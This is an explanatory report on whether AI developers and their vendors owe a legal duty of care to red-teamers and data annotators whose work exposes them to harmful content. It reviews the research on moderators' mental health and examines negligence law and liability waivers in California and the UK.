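# What duty of care AI developers owe red-teamers and data annotators

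## Who produces and labels harmful content for AI, and what is a duty of care?

AI developers, the companies that build models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, pay people to provoke, write, read and label violent, sexual and hateful material. Some of these people are red-teamers, who look for a model's faults by trying to make it produce harmful output. Others are data annotators, who label, rate or write the material that developers use to train and test models. Many of them never deal with the developer and get their tasks through a vendor, which is an outsourcing firm or online platform that supplies workers.

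Producing or labeling harmful content for AI can injure a person's mental health. This raises the question of who owes these workers a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to prevent such injuries. Courts have long asked the same question about mines, hospitals and police forces. The most similar occupation with a record of research and litigation is content moderation, in which people review users' posts for a platform.

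### Why developers need harmful examples

Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet, and can reproduce the abuse it contains. One way to reduce this is to filter the text. In 2021 OpenAI set out to build a detector for violence, hate speech and sexual abuse that could check ChatGPT's output before users saw it and help clean the training data of later models. Such a detector learns from labelled examples, so someone has to read each passage and mark what it contains.

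Developers also train the model itself to answer well or refuse. This requires examples of requests that a malicious or desperate user might type, and people to write good replies or judge the model's own. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which a contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, then rates and criticises a set of generated replies. In *Scale's role in building a safer internet*, Scale AI defends the use of harmful prompts, arguing that testing edge cases helps a model understand context and avoid harm. The argument is sound but limited, and Scale AI has an interest in making it because it sells such data.

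Red-teaming takes its name from US military exercises in which some of the army's own members played the enemy. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) finds four steps in most exercises on generative AI: organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to repair the model and test its successors. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) points out that the better testers are at drawing out bad behaviour, the worse the material they have to read. The client has asked for this disturbing material, unlike the dust in a factory, which is an unwanted by-product.

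Governments now rely on red-teaming too. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, since rescinded, called on developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to disclose their adversarial testing.

### Three jobs

The best-known red-teamers are developers' own staff and the experts they invite. Gillespie and colleagues describe how a tester takes on the persona of, say, a harasser or a sex trafficker, invents a plan that such a person might follow, and evaluates the output for harm. Staff testers usually have secure jobs, but they may be unable to refuse a request, and non-disclosure agreements can keep them from raising concerns in public. Developers often reward outside experts with prestige, job opportunities or free use of the model instead of money. OpenAI called on more than 50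 experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. WBUR (2024) interviewed two red-teamers, a philosophy professor and a lawyer, who had written a newspaper article about the work's "terrible human toll".

Platform workers do similar work at home, by the task. Outlier, which Scale AI owns, hires independent contractors to write prompts and evaluate responses. Surge AI does the same through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech. According to Futurism, under Surge's written guidelines for these contractors, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay about gay people pushing an "agenda" but should supply a good joke about gay people. The contractors have to make such distinctions in practice.

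AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Clients appear under code names such as Cabbage Patch. An on-screen timer records the work, and on some projects workers who exceed the allotted time earn nothing for the task. Scale AI promises its contributors warnings about sensitive content, weekly wellness sessions and the right to leave any project without penalty. But workers who wait days for a task and are paid only by the task still lose income whenever they decline one, even without a penalty.

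On open crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, the decision to warn workers may rest with one researcher or engineer, the "task designer". *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 task designers, opens with a composite scenario. A designer who wants to help build mental-health software posts a job labelling the emotional tone of online chats. A worker accepts it, finds messages to a suicide hotline, and loses days of sleep as symptoms of an existing trauma return.

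The third job is annotation at an outsourcing firm, where workers have a shift, a supervisor and usually an office. Covalen, a Dublin firm, supplies such workers to Meta. Some had previously told The Journal, an Irish news site, that they had to pretend to be a suicidal person or a paedophile to train Meta's model, Llama, not to comply (*Staff at Irish Meta client firm told 400 jobs at risk*). A woman who did the job for 14 months said that trainers must "think like a predator" (Irish Examiner, *'AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online'*).

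These workers are called annotators, but much of their work is red-teaming. The same is true of a Covalen project code-named Cannes, which The Next Web described in *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, following an investigation by WIRED. Hundreds of contractors posed as under-18s to test competitors' chatbots, and a single round used more than 45,000 prompts. One spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts included hundreds about suicide and self-harm and hundreds more about eating disorders.

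Workers on projects that no one would label as safety work are also exposed to harmful content. Cox (2026), in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, found that contractors assigned to judge the quality of image edits by Microsoft's Copilot repeatedly received users' requests to sexualise photographs of real women, along with pro-anorexia content. A developer that warns and supports only its designated safety testers will not reach these contractors.

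### One task, from developer to worker

The labelling behind ChatGPT's filter is the best-documented case of such a job being divided between companies. OpenAI supplied tens of thousands of snippets of text, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in graphic detail. It sent them to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi. Sama held the workers' contracts and decided who would read what. One worker, Richard Mathenge, had begun by picking out people and vehicles in laser scans for self-driving cars. When that project ended, Sama moved him to OpenAI's texts, TheWrap reported. Workers on the account later said in a petition that nobody had adequately warned them how brutal the material would be.

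OpenAI told TheWrap that it believed it was paying $12.50 an hour for each contractor. A Sama spokesperson put the wages at between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, according to *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*. The headline of Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) gives the lower end of that range. Both companies' figures can be true, since the developer pays the vendor's price and the vendor sets the wage. Sama said it offered counselling. Workers said productivity demands made it hard to reach, according to BigDATAwire.

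Control over the pace of work varies by contract, and on a later Sama project the developer, Meta, was directly involved. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) follows an annotator, given the pseudonym Grace, who worked nights in Nairobi. Sama's software logged her attendance, while Meta's system recorded her daily productivity and bathroom breaks. Sama paid her about $230 a month before tax. In April 2026 Meta gave notice that it was ending the contract, and Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies. Meta said that Sama was the employer, and Sama said that it complied with Kenyan law.

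Knowledge about the work is divided in the same way as money and control. *SURE* (2026) presents a safety dataset for which researchers wrote detailed guidelines and a data company hired the crowdworkers. The researchers instructed the company to warn workers that the data might contain harmful content, but did not require it to report the workers' characteristics. The researchers therefore knew the material best but knew very little about the workers reading it, including whether any had a history that made the work dangerous for them.

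Outsiders know even less about who does this work. SOMO, a Dutch centre that researches multinational companies, counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. It reported that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

### The injuries in question

A psychosocial hazard is a feature of work that can cause psychological injury. For red-teamers and data annotators, these hazards include traumatic content and quotas that leave no time to recover, and the two can act together.

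Secondary traumatic stress, or vicarious trauma, means trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering. For example, an annotator who has only read about an assault may have nightmares about it. Gillespie and colleagues note that the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis includes repeated work-related exposure to traumatic content among its criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent what one believes is wrong. It is a particular worry for red-teamers, who must play the abuser as well as read about abuse. One red-teamer proposed a motto for the work: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) points out that research on red-teamers is still thin. Much of the evidence comes from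 content moderators.

### The four elements of negligence

In common-law countries such as Kenya, Ireland, Britain and the United States, where judges' decisions make much of the law, a person injured by someone else's carelessness can sue for negligence. The claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

A Dublin vendor hires Aoife, a hypothetical annotator, to label what it describes as customer-service chats. Instead, she spends her days reading accounts of child abuse. After a month she tells her supervisor that she cannot sleep, and the vendor raises her quota. A psychiatrist later diagnoses her with PTSD.

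Aoife can easily show that the vendor owes her a duty of reasonable care, because it is her employer. It is much harder to show that the developer that sent the texts owes her any duty. To prove breach, she must show that the vendor did less than a reasonable employer would have done, and the misleading description and the ignored complaint both help her. An employer does not have to guarantee safety, so a vendor that had warned her, rotated her tasks and acted on her complaint might win even though she fell ill.

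To prove causation, she must show that the carelessness, and not merely the job, caused her illness. The vendor's lawyers will ask about earlier traumas, previous moderation work, and whether she would have taken the job even with a full warning. She must also show damage, which means a loss that the law recognises. Her diagnosis probably qualifies, though ordinary distress would not in many courts. The claim fails if she cannot prove any one of the elements.

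### Other sources of duty

The duty in negligence does not depend on a signed contract, but a court will normally award damages only after someone has suffered harm and sued. Under safety statutes, an inspector can order an employer to control a hazard, or seek a penalty, before anyone falls ill, though the worker may receive no money as a result. Statutes can also replace the negligence claim. In most US states, an employee's usual remedy against the employer is workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays without proof of fault.

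A contract creates further duties, but generally only between the parties who made it. Meta told The Journal that it required outsourcing firms to provide on-site support, such as access to mental health resources. If Meta's agreement with Covalen includes that requirement, Covalen owes that duty to Meta, and an annotator who never signed the agreement will usually struggle to enforce it in court.

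Ethical duties concern what a developer ought to do, whether or not a court would compel it. University ethics boards enforce these duties to some extent, but mainly for research intended for publication. Qian and colleagues observe that commercial tasks may receive an opaque internal review or none at all. A developer that omits one warning can breach all these duties at once, or only the ethical one.

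Workers' legal protections also depend on their employment status. An employee works under an employer's direction and gets the minimum wage, the protection of safety law and injury insurance. An independent contractor, at least in theory, runs their own business and has few of these protections. A company misclassifies a worker if it calls them a contractor when the law would count them as an employee, whatever the contract says. A former contractor alleged this in a suit against Scale AI in December 2024. Employment status is a separate problem from outsourcing. Grace had an employer, though it was not the company whose systems measured her work, while an Outlier worker may have no employer at all.

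### Three tests for a protection

A protection is enforceable if a worker, a union or a regulator can compel the developer or vendor to provide it, and can get a remedy if they do not. It is effective if it reduces injury, not merely if it is offered. When nobody used the on-call therapists at a public red-teaming event, the organisers inferred that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that low use does not necessarily mean few people needed help. Workers at Sama, for example, might have stayed away because its counsellors had lunch with top management, as Grace told Arends.

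A protection is compatible with safety research if developers can still find and fix dangerous faults under it. A ban on showing abusive text to any worker would prevent a lot of injury, but it would leave developers with no one to check whether a filter recognises abuse. A right to skip disturbing tasks leaves the research largely intact, but it may be only a promise on a company's web page, and it helps only workers who can afford to use it.

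## What harm does the work do, and how strong is the evidence?

Content moderators report a lot of psychological distress, and those with the most frequent exposure to disturbing material report the most distress. It is harder to establish how much of that distress the job caused. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few very recent studies that set out to measure or improve reviewers' well-being, and little agreement on what such studies should measure. For red-teamers and data annotators, much of the evidence comes from interviews, small samples and comparisons with other jobs.

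### Surveys of content moderators

*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence et al., 2024) reports an anonymous online survey from Middlesex University in London, with which later researchers compare their own results. The team advertised the survey through professional networks and social media, and asked moderators to pass it on to colleagues. It included the CORE-10, a ten-question scale that covers anxiety, depression, trauma and risk of self-harm over the past week. Of the 188 moderators who completed the scale, 53% scored above the threshold that separates clinical from non-clinical groups, 34.6% had moderate to severe distress, and 6.9% scored in the healthy range.

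*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) misreports this result, saying that 93.1% had moderate to severe distress. That figure is the share outside the healthy range, which includes people with low or mild distress.

The survey had no comparison group, and moderators hurt by the job had more reason to answer it. To reduce that bias, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed moderators at one international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. About 80% of them responded, 160 people in all. Of these, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress, and another 24.4% were in the healthy range.

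Self-selection probably explains part of the drop, but the two groups also differed. The company's moderators were younger, mostly men, and had done the job for 21 months on average, compared with 52 months in the first survey. About 44% saw distressing material less than once a month or never. A quarter is therefore a reasonable estimate for a whole workforce with fairly light exposure, but it may well be too low for people who look at child abuse every day.

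The differences within each survey are more informative than the overall rates. At the company, moderators who saw distressing material daily scored 4.7 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it less than monthly. They all worked for the same firm, so a bad employer cannot easily explain the gap. But moderators judged for themselves how often they saw distressing material, and a person who is already anxious may count more of the day's material as distressing.

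In the earlier survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once Spence and colleagues accounted for whether moderators talked to their coworkers, got feedback on the value of their work, and felt bad about taking breaks. Support may protect people from the effects of the material, but distress may also make people talk less and feel guiltier about stopping. Spence and colleagues suggest that trouble disengaging from the work could be a symptom.

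The worst survey results come from Africa. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok through outsourcing firms. Their average CORE-10 score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 that Spence and DeMarco recorded, and 55% scored above 20. Spence's "moderate to severe" band starts at a lower score, so comparing the percentages understates the gap.

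Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited by sending flyers to online groups of moderators, where people with grievances may be easier to find. They avoided recruiting Meta's current moderators, for fear of exposing them to scrutiny by their employers. The figure for Meta, 78% with scores in the top bands, therefore describes only former moderators.

Disturbing content was one of several pressures on these workers. Some were migrants whose work permits had expired, and one described his heart failing whenever he saw a police officer. Others could not cover their rent. In the statistical model, each step up a seven-step scale of exposure was associated with 0.9 more points of distress. Former moderators who had found another job scored 4.1 points lower on distress than those who had not, a difference equal to between four and five steps of exposure.

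Former TikTok moderators had higher average distress than current ones (21.1 versus 17.2). Abdelkadir and colleagues take this as evidence of lasting trauma, and their interviewees describe flashbacks and fear long after leaving. But the figures come from different people measured at one point in time. The most distressed moderators may have been the first to quit, and any loss of income after quitting may have added to their distress.

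### What changes when a clinician asks

A questionnaire can flag people who probably have a disorder, but diagnosing one takes a clinical assessment. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used both. The study began with a survey of 166 moderators who worked for contractors, and it targeted India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On the questionnaires, 25.9% crossed the threshold for probable PTSD and 48.5% the threshold for depression.

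They then studied 19 moderators in the Seattle area. A similar share, five people (26.3%), screened positive for PTSD on the questionnaire, but trained interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in one of the 19. The sample is too small to give a reliable correction factor, but the difference is a good reason not to turn "a quarter screened positive" into "a quarter have PTSD".

The Seattle study also had a comparison group of 26 data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see disturbing material. They resembled the moderators in pay, education and working hours. On the questionnaires, 42.1% of the moderators and 30.8% of the comparison group crossed the threshold for depression, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the comparison group, readers might have attributed the moderators' entire rate to the content.

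Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times more likely to have a current mood disorder. That ratio is based on three cases among 19 moderators and none among the 26 people in the comparison group. If three cases fell at random among these 45 people, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed on depression or mood disorders.

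A second result is much weaker than it looks. Interviewers gave the moderators an average PTSD severity score of about 5 out of 80, against 0.04 for the comparison group, a very large difference in statistical terms. But they rated symptoms only in people who had experienced what the diagnostic manual counts as a trauma. All 19 moderators qualified because of their job, while only one comparison worker qualified at all. That worker scored 1 and the rest of the group counted as 0, which produced the 0.04 average. On the self-report questionnaire, which did not have this problem, the groups' PTSD scores did not differ significantly.

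The groups differed most clearly in physical symptoms such as headaches and stomach trouble. Seventeen of the 19 moderators reported moderate or worse symptoms, compared with half of the comparison group, though this gap had also shrunk three months later. Hazardous drinking was more common in the comparison group, with ten cases among 26 workers, compared with two among the moderators.

These moderators were fairly privileged. More than half earned at least $90,000 a year, and on average they spent 4.7 hours a day on potentially distressing content. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between daily hours and symptoms in either of their samples, and suggest that employers' caps on daily hours left too little variation to detect one. Little can be inferred from this result about people who do the work for eight hours without a break.

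### The Kenyan diagnoses

Dr Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed former Facebook moderators who had worked for Sama between 2019 and 2023 and were suing Meta and Sama. According to Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, 144 of the 185 claimants volunteered for assessment, and Kanyanya classed 81% of those 144 as having severe PTSD.

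The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* recounts his affidavit. The moderators told him they had to review graphic content for eight consecutive hours a day, and sometimes ten. Many cried during the sessions. In his opinion, many were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped the work.

An 81% rate is far higher than the estimate Gauthier and colleagues cite, that about 4% of people develop PTSD after a potentially traumatic event. Selection must account for some of the difference, because illness gives people more reason to sue and gives claimants more reason to see a psychiatrist.

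Simple arithmetic puts a limit on part of that effect. About 117 people had severe PTSD. Even if none of the 41 claimants who stayed away had it, the share among all claimants would still be 63%. Sama made all 260 moderators at its Nairobi hub redundant in 2023. If every claimant came from that group, and nobody outside the lawsuit had severe PTSD, the share among the 260 would be 45%. The last figure is only a rough guide because some claimants may have left earlier, but selection alone is unlikely to have produced these numbers from a healthy workforce.

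Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the lawsuit, went much further and told CNN that moderating Facebook gives lifelong PTSD to almost everyone who does it. The assessments cannot support this, because they covered only people who were suing, and a year is too short to call an illness lifelong.

A diagnosis made for a lawsuit is useful evidence of damage in court. A psychiatrist who sees a claimant in person can explore symptoms that a ten-question scale would miss, and the other side can challenge the opinion. The diagnosis is weaker evidence of how common the harm is, for the reasons above, and of what caused it. The psychiatrist and the claimants knew what the assessments were for, and there was no comparison group, such as Sama workers who had labelled street scenes.

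The claimants also describe other pressures that could make a person ill. They say that migrants among them had to share dormitories with strangers and arrived on business visas instead of work permits, and all of them lost their jobs. A scientist would want to separate the effects of these pressures from those of watching murders and suicides on screen, but a court may not need to do so completely, because the same companies may be responsible for both. The dispute continued in November 2026, when The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation for the workers (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

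### Red-teamers and labellers

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of AI work of this kind. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft itself builds and tests AI. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. More than a third of those surveyed did more than one of these jobs. Nine did some red-teaming, but only four of those nine did it exclusively.

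The red-teamers spent less time with harmful material than the other participants, with a median of 15 hours a week in stretches of an hour and a half. Across the whole sample, 61% of participants reviewed or generated content for 30 to 40 hours a week, and the median unbroken stretch was three and a half hours. People with longer exposure slept worse, but on average participants rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare.

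Those averages do not suggest a workforce in crisis, but the interviews show a kind of harm that a question about nightmares would miss. One tester had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers talk, then work through what they had learned with the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red-teaming, the guiltier they could feel about having made the model produce something harmful.

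Some red-teamers sent the model prompts from a prepared list and judged its replies. One found this reassuring because they could think, "okay, I didn't come up with this." The remark suggests that it matters whether testers write the prompts themselves, apart from what they have to read. But this is one person's remark, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare people who used ready-made prompts with people who wrote their own.

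*AURA* cannot give a rate of illness because, with nine red-teamers, one person's answer moves any percentage by eleven points. Its sample also leans towards people in secure jobs. Technology companies and their vendors helped pass on the invitation, 78% of respondents were full-time employees, and all of them had access to professional support such as therapy. An Outlier contractor paid by the task, or a Covalen trainer told to think like a predator, works under different conditions. I expect their results to be worse, but *AURA* has no evidence on this.

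### Is acting the wrongdoer a separate hazard?

Pendse and colleagues base a general argument on the guilt that some red-teamers describe. They call red-teaming "interactional labor" because the tester acts out a role and creates the harmful material with the model. Unlike moderators, who find threats that other people have written, red-teamers have to think of threats themselves.

They offer two explanations of why this might hurt. One is moral injury, and the other is the psychologist Higgins's theory that people become distressed when they see a gap between who they are and who they think they ought to be. For example, someone who spends the morning writing persuasive advice for a child abuser may start to wonder what sort of person they are if they can do it well.

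If the argument is right, a developer could cap viewing hours and filter the worst outputs without removing the part of the tester's job that causes the harm. But the argument relies heavily on analogies, some stronger than others.

The analogy with soldiers has the best statistical support. Pendse and colleagues cite several studies in which American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than those who had not, even after the researchers controlled for exposure to violence. That control matters because it separates the effect of killing from the effect of witnessing violence. But the soldiers killed real people, whereas a red-teamer has no victim, can stop at any time, and may believe that the exercise will protect someone. Moral injury requires a person to feel that they have done wrong, and many testers may feel that they have done right.

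Slaughterhouse work is a closer comparison in that it is repetitive, legal and paid. Workers there report intrusive thoughts and have higher rates of depression and anxiety than the general population, which Pendse and colleagues link to their active part in the killing. But these workers kill real animals, and their job is also physically hard and often badly paid. Any of these could explain the higher rates.

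The virtual-reality experiment directly addresses the objection that nobody gets hurt. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study, an experimenter told volunteers to give electric shocks to a learner who made mistakes in a memory test. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know that. Slater and colleagues repeated the set-up with a computer-generated learner, and participants knew from the start that she was not real. They still showed physical signs of stress. When participants communicated with her only through text, their stress responses were weaker but still above their resting level.

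So people can react to harming a character they know to be unreal. Pendse and colleagues go a little further, saying that such encounters cause "extended states of distress". But a racing heart during a laboratory session is very different from insomnia after a year of red-teaming, and we can't learn from the experiment whether the reaction builds up or fades with repetition. The learner also appeared to suffer, whereas a red-teamer who asks a model for bomb instructions faces nobody in pain. A red-teamer who plays an abuser opposite a chatbot in the role of a child is much closer to the position of Slater's participants.

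Red-teamers give mixed reports of how the work affects them. Some describe guilt, poor sleep and symptoms of PTSD, while those in Anthropic's own well-being survey felt positive about their tasks. The argument that acting the wrongdoer is worse than reading what wrongdoers write is plausible, and strong enough to justify precautions for work that involves sustained role-play, but no one has shown that it is true. A fairly simple experiment could test it by having some testers write prompts while others read the resulting conversations, then comparing how the two groups felt over the following weeks.

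### Images, video and text

Most of the moderators in these studies worked with several kinds of material. The Kenyan claimants watched videos of murders and suicides, and TikTok's moderators mainly watch video. The Seattle moderators' job description covered text, photographs, audio and video. None of these studies reports a separate rate of illness for people who only read text.

This is a serious gap for AI work, much of which involves text. In *AURA*, eight of the nine red-teamers worked with text and six with images. Sama's workers also labelled text snippets for OpenAI, and some of them have described severe harm in interviews and in their petition. Their testimony is good evidence that reading such material can be unbearable for some people, but it does not show how often that happens or whether video would have been worse for them.

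The text-only version of the Milgram experiment suggests that text provokes a weaker reaction than sight and sound, though still a measurable one. People who habitually think in pictures may be more vulnerable. Gauthier and colleagues found that, among the international moderators in their study who had experienced a trauma, these people had more severe PTSD symptoms. A vivid imagination could turn a written description into something close to an image, which software cannot blur. But those moderators also looked at real images, and the pattern did not reappear in the smaller American sample, so the idea remains a guess.

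Text from a model further complicates diagnosis. The American diagnostic manual's criterion for work-related exposure, which Gauthier and colleagues quote, refers to the "aversive details" of traumatic events, such as the details of child abuse that police officers repeatedly hear. A written account of a real assault fits that wording, but a story that a model made up describes no real event. A defendant could therefore argue that the worker who read it was never exposed to a trauma in the manual's sense. The worker might still qualify for another diagnosis, such as depression, but the difference could matter a good deal where compensation depends on the diagnosis.

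### Selection, baselines and time

Self-selection can lower the measured rates as well as raise them. A survey of current staff misses people who left because they could not bear the job. Spence and colleagues found no link between time in the role and distress, and noted that those who stay may be the ones who can cope. Abdelkadir and colleagues, whose sample included many people who had left, did find lower well-being among those who had done the work longer.

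A bigger problem is that neither of Gauthier and colleagues' samples was assessed before the job began, and the other surveys also questioned people only after they had started. In Seattle, 11 of the 19 moderators had had major depression at some point in their lives, against 7 of the 26 comparison workers. Moderation may have caused some of those episodes. People with a history of depression may also be more likely to take such work, or to accept it when better jobs are closed to them. According to Kanyanya's affidavit, recruiters in Kenya had to look for young people from marginalised areas, who may have had troubles before they started.

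Studies follow people only briefly, if at all. Gauthier and colleagues followed up after three months, and by then several differences had faded. The Kenyan assessments took place about a year after the work ended, but each person was assessed only once, so the results cannot show whether anyone was getting better.

Employers are in the best position to fill these gaps. A vendor could assess recruits before their first shift, every few months after that, and again after they leave. It could also start some of them on harmless material and others on violent material, with their agreement, and compare the results. Spence and DeMarco point out that much of the research stays inside private companies, and that findings about employees' mental health could expose a company to legal claims. Employers may therefore have a reason not to find out whether the work causes illness, or at least not to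 publish what they find.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the decision being made. A developer doesn't need a precise rate of PTSD to decide whether to limit exposure. It is enough that two surveys link daily exposure to more distress, a plausible mechanism exists, and some workers have become seriously ill. Aoife, the hypothetical Dublin annotator, has to prove the narrower claim that her employer's carelessness made her ill. Surveys can show that the work might cause her kind of illness, but for the rest she will need her medical records from before the job, the date her sleep problems began, and her complaint to her supervisor.

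## Can a waiver or a signed warning free the developer from liability?

In California and the United Kingdom, a waiver cannot free an employer from liability for carelessly injuring an employee's mental health, and a signed warning alone does not free anyone from liability. Freelance red-teamers and annotators in California have less protection, because courts there sometimes enforce waivers of claims for ordinary carelessness. An arbitration clause formally leaves the worker's claim intact, but it is often more effective than a waiver at keeping a company out of court.

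### Five documents

A new worker may have to sign several documents at once, and they affect a later injury claim in very different ways.

| Document | What the worker agrees to | Effect on an injury claim |
|---|---|---|
| Liability waiver | To give up the right to sue for injury | Ends the claim, if a court enforces the waiver |
| Acknowledgement form | That the company has told them of a risk | Leaves the claim intact, but gives the company evidence that the worker knew |
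| Informed consent | To go ahead after a full explanation and a real chance to refuse | Leaves a claim for careless treatment, but makes it harder to object to the exposure itself |
| Confidentiality agreement | To keep the client, the project or the material secret | Leaves the claim intact, but can stop workers from comparing experiences |
| Arbitration clause with a class-action ban | To take disputes to a private arbitrator, one worker at a time | Leaves the claim intact, but removes the judge, the jury and the fellow claimants |

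A document's heading does not determine whether it is a waiver or a warning. A sentence releasing the company from all claims is a waiver, even in a form headed "Informed consent."

### The Accenture form

On 20 December 2019, Accenture sent a two-page form titled "Acknowledgement" to moderators at the YouTube moderation site it ran in Austin, Texas, to sign electronically. Four days earlier, The Verge had published an investigation into PTSD among workers there. In a boxed statement at the end of the form, moderators accepted that the content might affect their mental health and "could even lead to Post Traumatic Stress Disorder". They also agreed to use Accenture's wellness programme and to tell a supervisor or human resources adviser if the work was harming them. According to Silicon Republic's summary of a Financial Times report, Accenture gave a similar form to Facebook's moderators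 at a European site.

The wording that The Verge published does not give up the right to sue or to claim compensation. It is an acknowledgement with instructions that could matter a good deal in a dispute. The moderator agrees to monitor their own health because their symptoms are "primarily only apparent to me", and to find outside care if they need more than Accenture provides. If a moderator fell ill without telling anyone, Accenture's lawyers could ask why they had broken that promise. But a moderator who did speak up, as Aoife did when she told her supervisor that she could not sleep, would have put Accenture on notice, and Accenture would then have to explain how it responded.

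Lawyers who spoke to The Verge saw other problems. Alreen Haeggquist, who represents employees in California, thought it would be illegal to force workers to disclose a disability to their employer. The moderators' form also included the line "this job is not for everyone", which labour lawyers said could suggest that Accenture might dismiss people who became disabled by the work. Accenture replied that it was not asking about disabilities or medical conditions, and that for years it had given new employees a general disclosure of this kind, which it regularly updated so that people understood their work. It would not say why the PTSD warning went out days after the investigation, or whether it would use the signatures as a defence in lawsuits.

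The two sides also disagreed about whether moderators had to sign. Accenture told The Verge that signing was voluntary, and told the Financial Times that existing staff who did not sign the updated form would face no consequences. Two employees said Accenture had threatened to fire them if they refused. The form called "strict adherence" to its requirements mandatory and mentioned dismissal as a possible penalty. A moderator could reasonably have taken that as a reason to sign, whatever Accenture intended.

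MyJoyOnline reported that Facebook and Google both said they had not reviewed the form, and YouTube told Tubefilter (2020) that it had not instructed Accenture to make anyone sign it. So the platforms, which knew the most about the material, left Accenture to decide what to tell the people who would watch it.

### Waivers in California

Suppose a freelance red-teamer in Los Angeles signs a contract promising never to sue the developer for psychological injury. Whether a court will enforce the promise depends first on how badly the developer behaved.

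Section 1668 of California's Civil Code makes it contrary to public policy for a contract to exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, for "willful injury to the person or property of another", or for a violation of law. In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a release from liability for wilful injury is invalid, even between two businesses that bargained over it. Nor can a contract limit the damages for such injury, since otherwise companies could agree on a price for injuring people deliberately. So if a developer knowingly described accounts of child abuse as customer-service chats, a waiver would not protect it from a claim for fraud.

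The next level down is gross negligence. Liu cites a 2007 decision in which the court refused to enforce agreements that would remove the duty to meet "even a minimal standard of care". A developer that kept assigning violent role-play to testers after several of them had broken down might be grossly negligent.

Most claims would allege only ordinary negligence, such as a poor warning or too few breaks. Whether a waiver bars these claims depends on a test from *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963). Hugo Tunkl was in great pain and under sedation when he signed a release on admission to a research hospital in Los Angeles. A jury found that he knew or should have known what the release meant. The California Supreme Court still struck it down, because a contract between a hospital and its patient affects the public interest.

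Justice Tobriner's opinion gives six signs of such a contract, and a contract need only show some of them:

- The business is of a type that people generally think suitable for public regulation.
- It performs a service of great importance to the public, often a practical necessity.
- It offers that service to anyone who meets its standards.
- It has a decisive advantage in bargaining.
- It uses a standard form, and offers no way to pay more in return for protection against negligence.
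- The customer comes under its control and is exposed to its carelessness.

The last three fit an annotator who accepts a platform's standard terms and works under its timer. The first three fit less well, because they describe a business that sells a service to the public, while a labelling platform buys labour. But a footnote in Tobriner's opinion cites cases in which courts refused to enforce similar waivers in employment contracts, so the idea extends to workers as well as customers. A freelance annotator would have a good, though not certain, argument against the waiver, and a law professor who negotiated the terms of a week's red-teaming would have a weaker one.

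The hospital also argued that lawsuits would divert money from medical research, and that research involves treatments that have no fixed standard of care yet. Tobriner answered that patients would still have to prove negligence, and that the standard of care would reflect that the treatment was experimental. A developer could make the same argument about red-teaming, and a court should give the same answer. It would ask what a reasonable developer would do when running a new and disturbing kind of test.

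Employees have firmer protection. Under section 5000 of the California Labor Code, no contract can exempt an employer from paying workers' compensation. A worker can settle a claim, but under section 5001 the settlement is valid only if the appeals board or a referee approves it. These rules protect only the insurance payment and do not give the worker a right to sue for more. Where the compensation scheme does not apply, an injured employee can sue for negligence under another part of the code, and section 2804 voids any agreement to waive that part's protections.

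### Waivers in the United Kingdom

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, section 2 of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from using a contract term or notice to exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury resulting from negligence. Scotland has a similar rule. The ban applies no matter how clear the term is or how fairly the parties bargained over it. The Act defines personal injury to include "any impairment of physical or mental condition", so psychiatric illness is covered.

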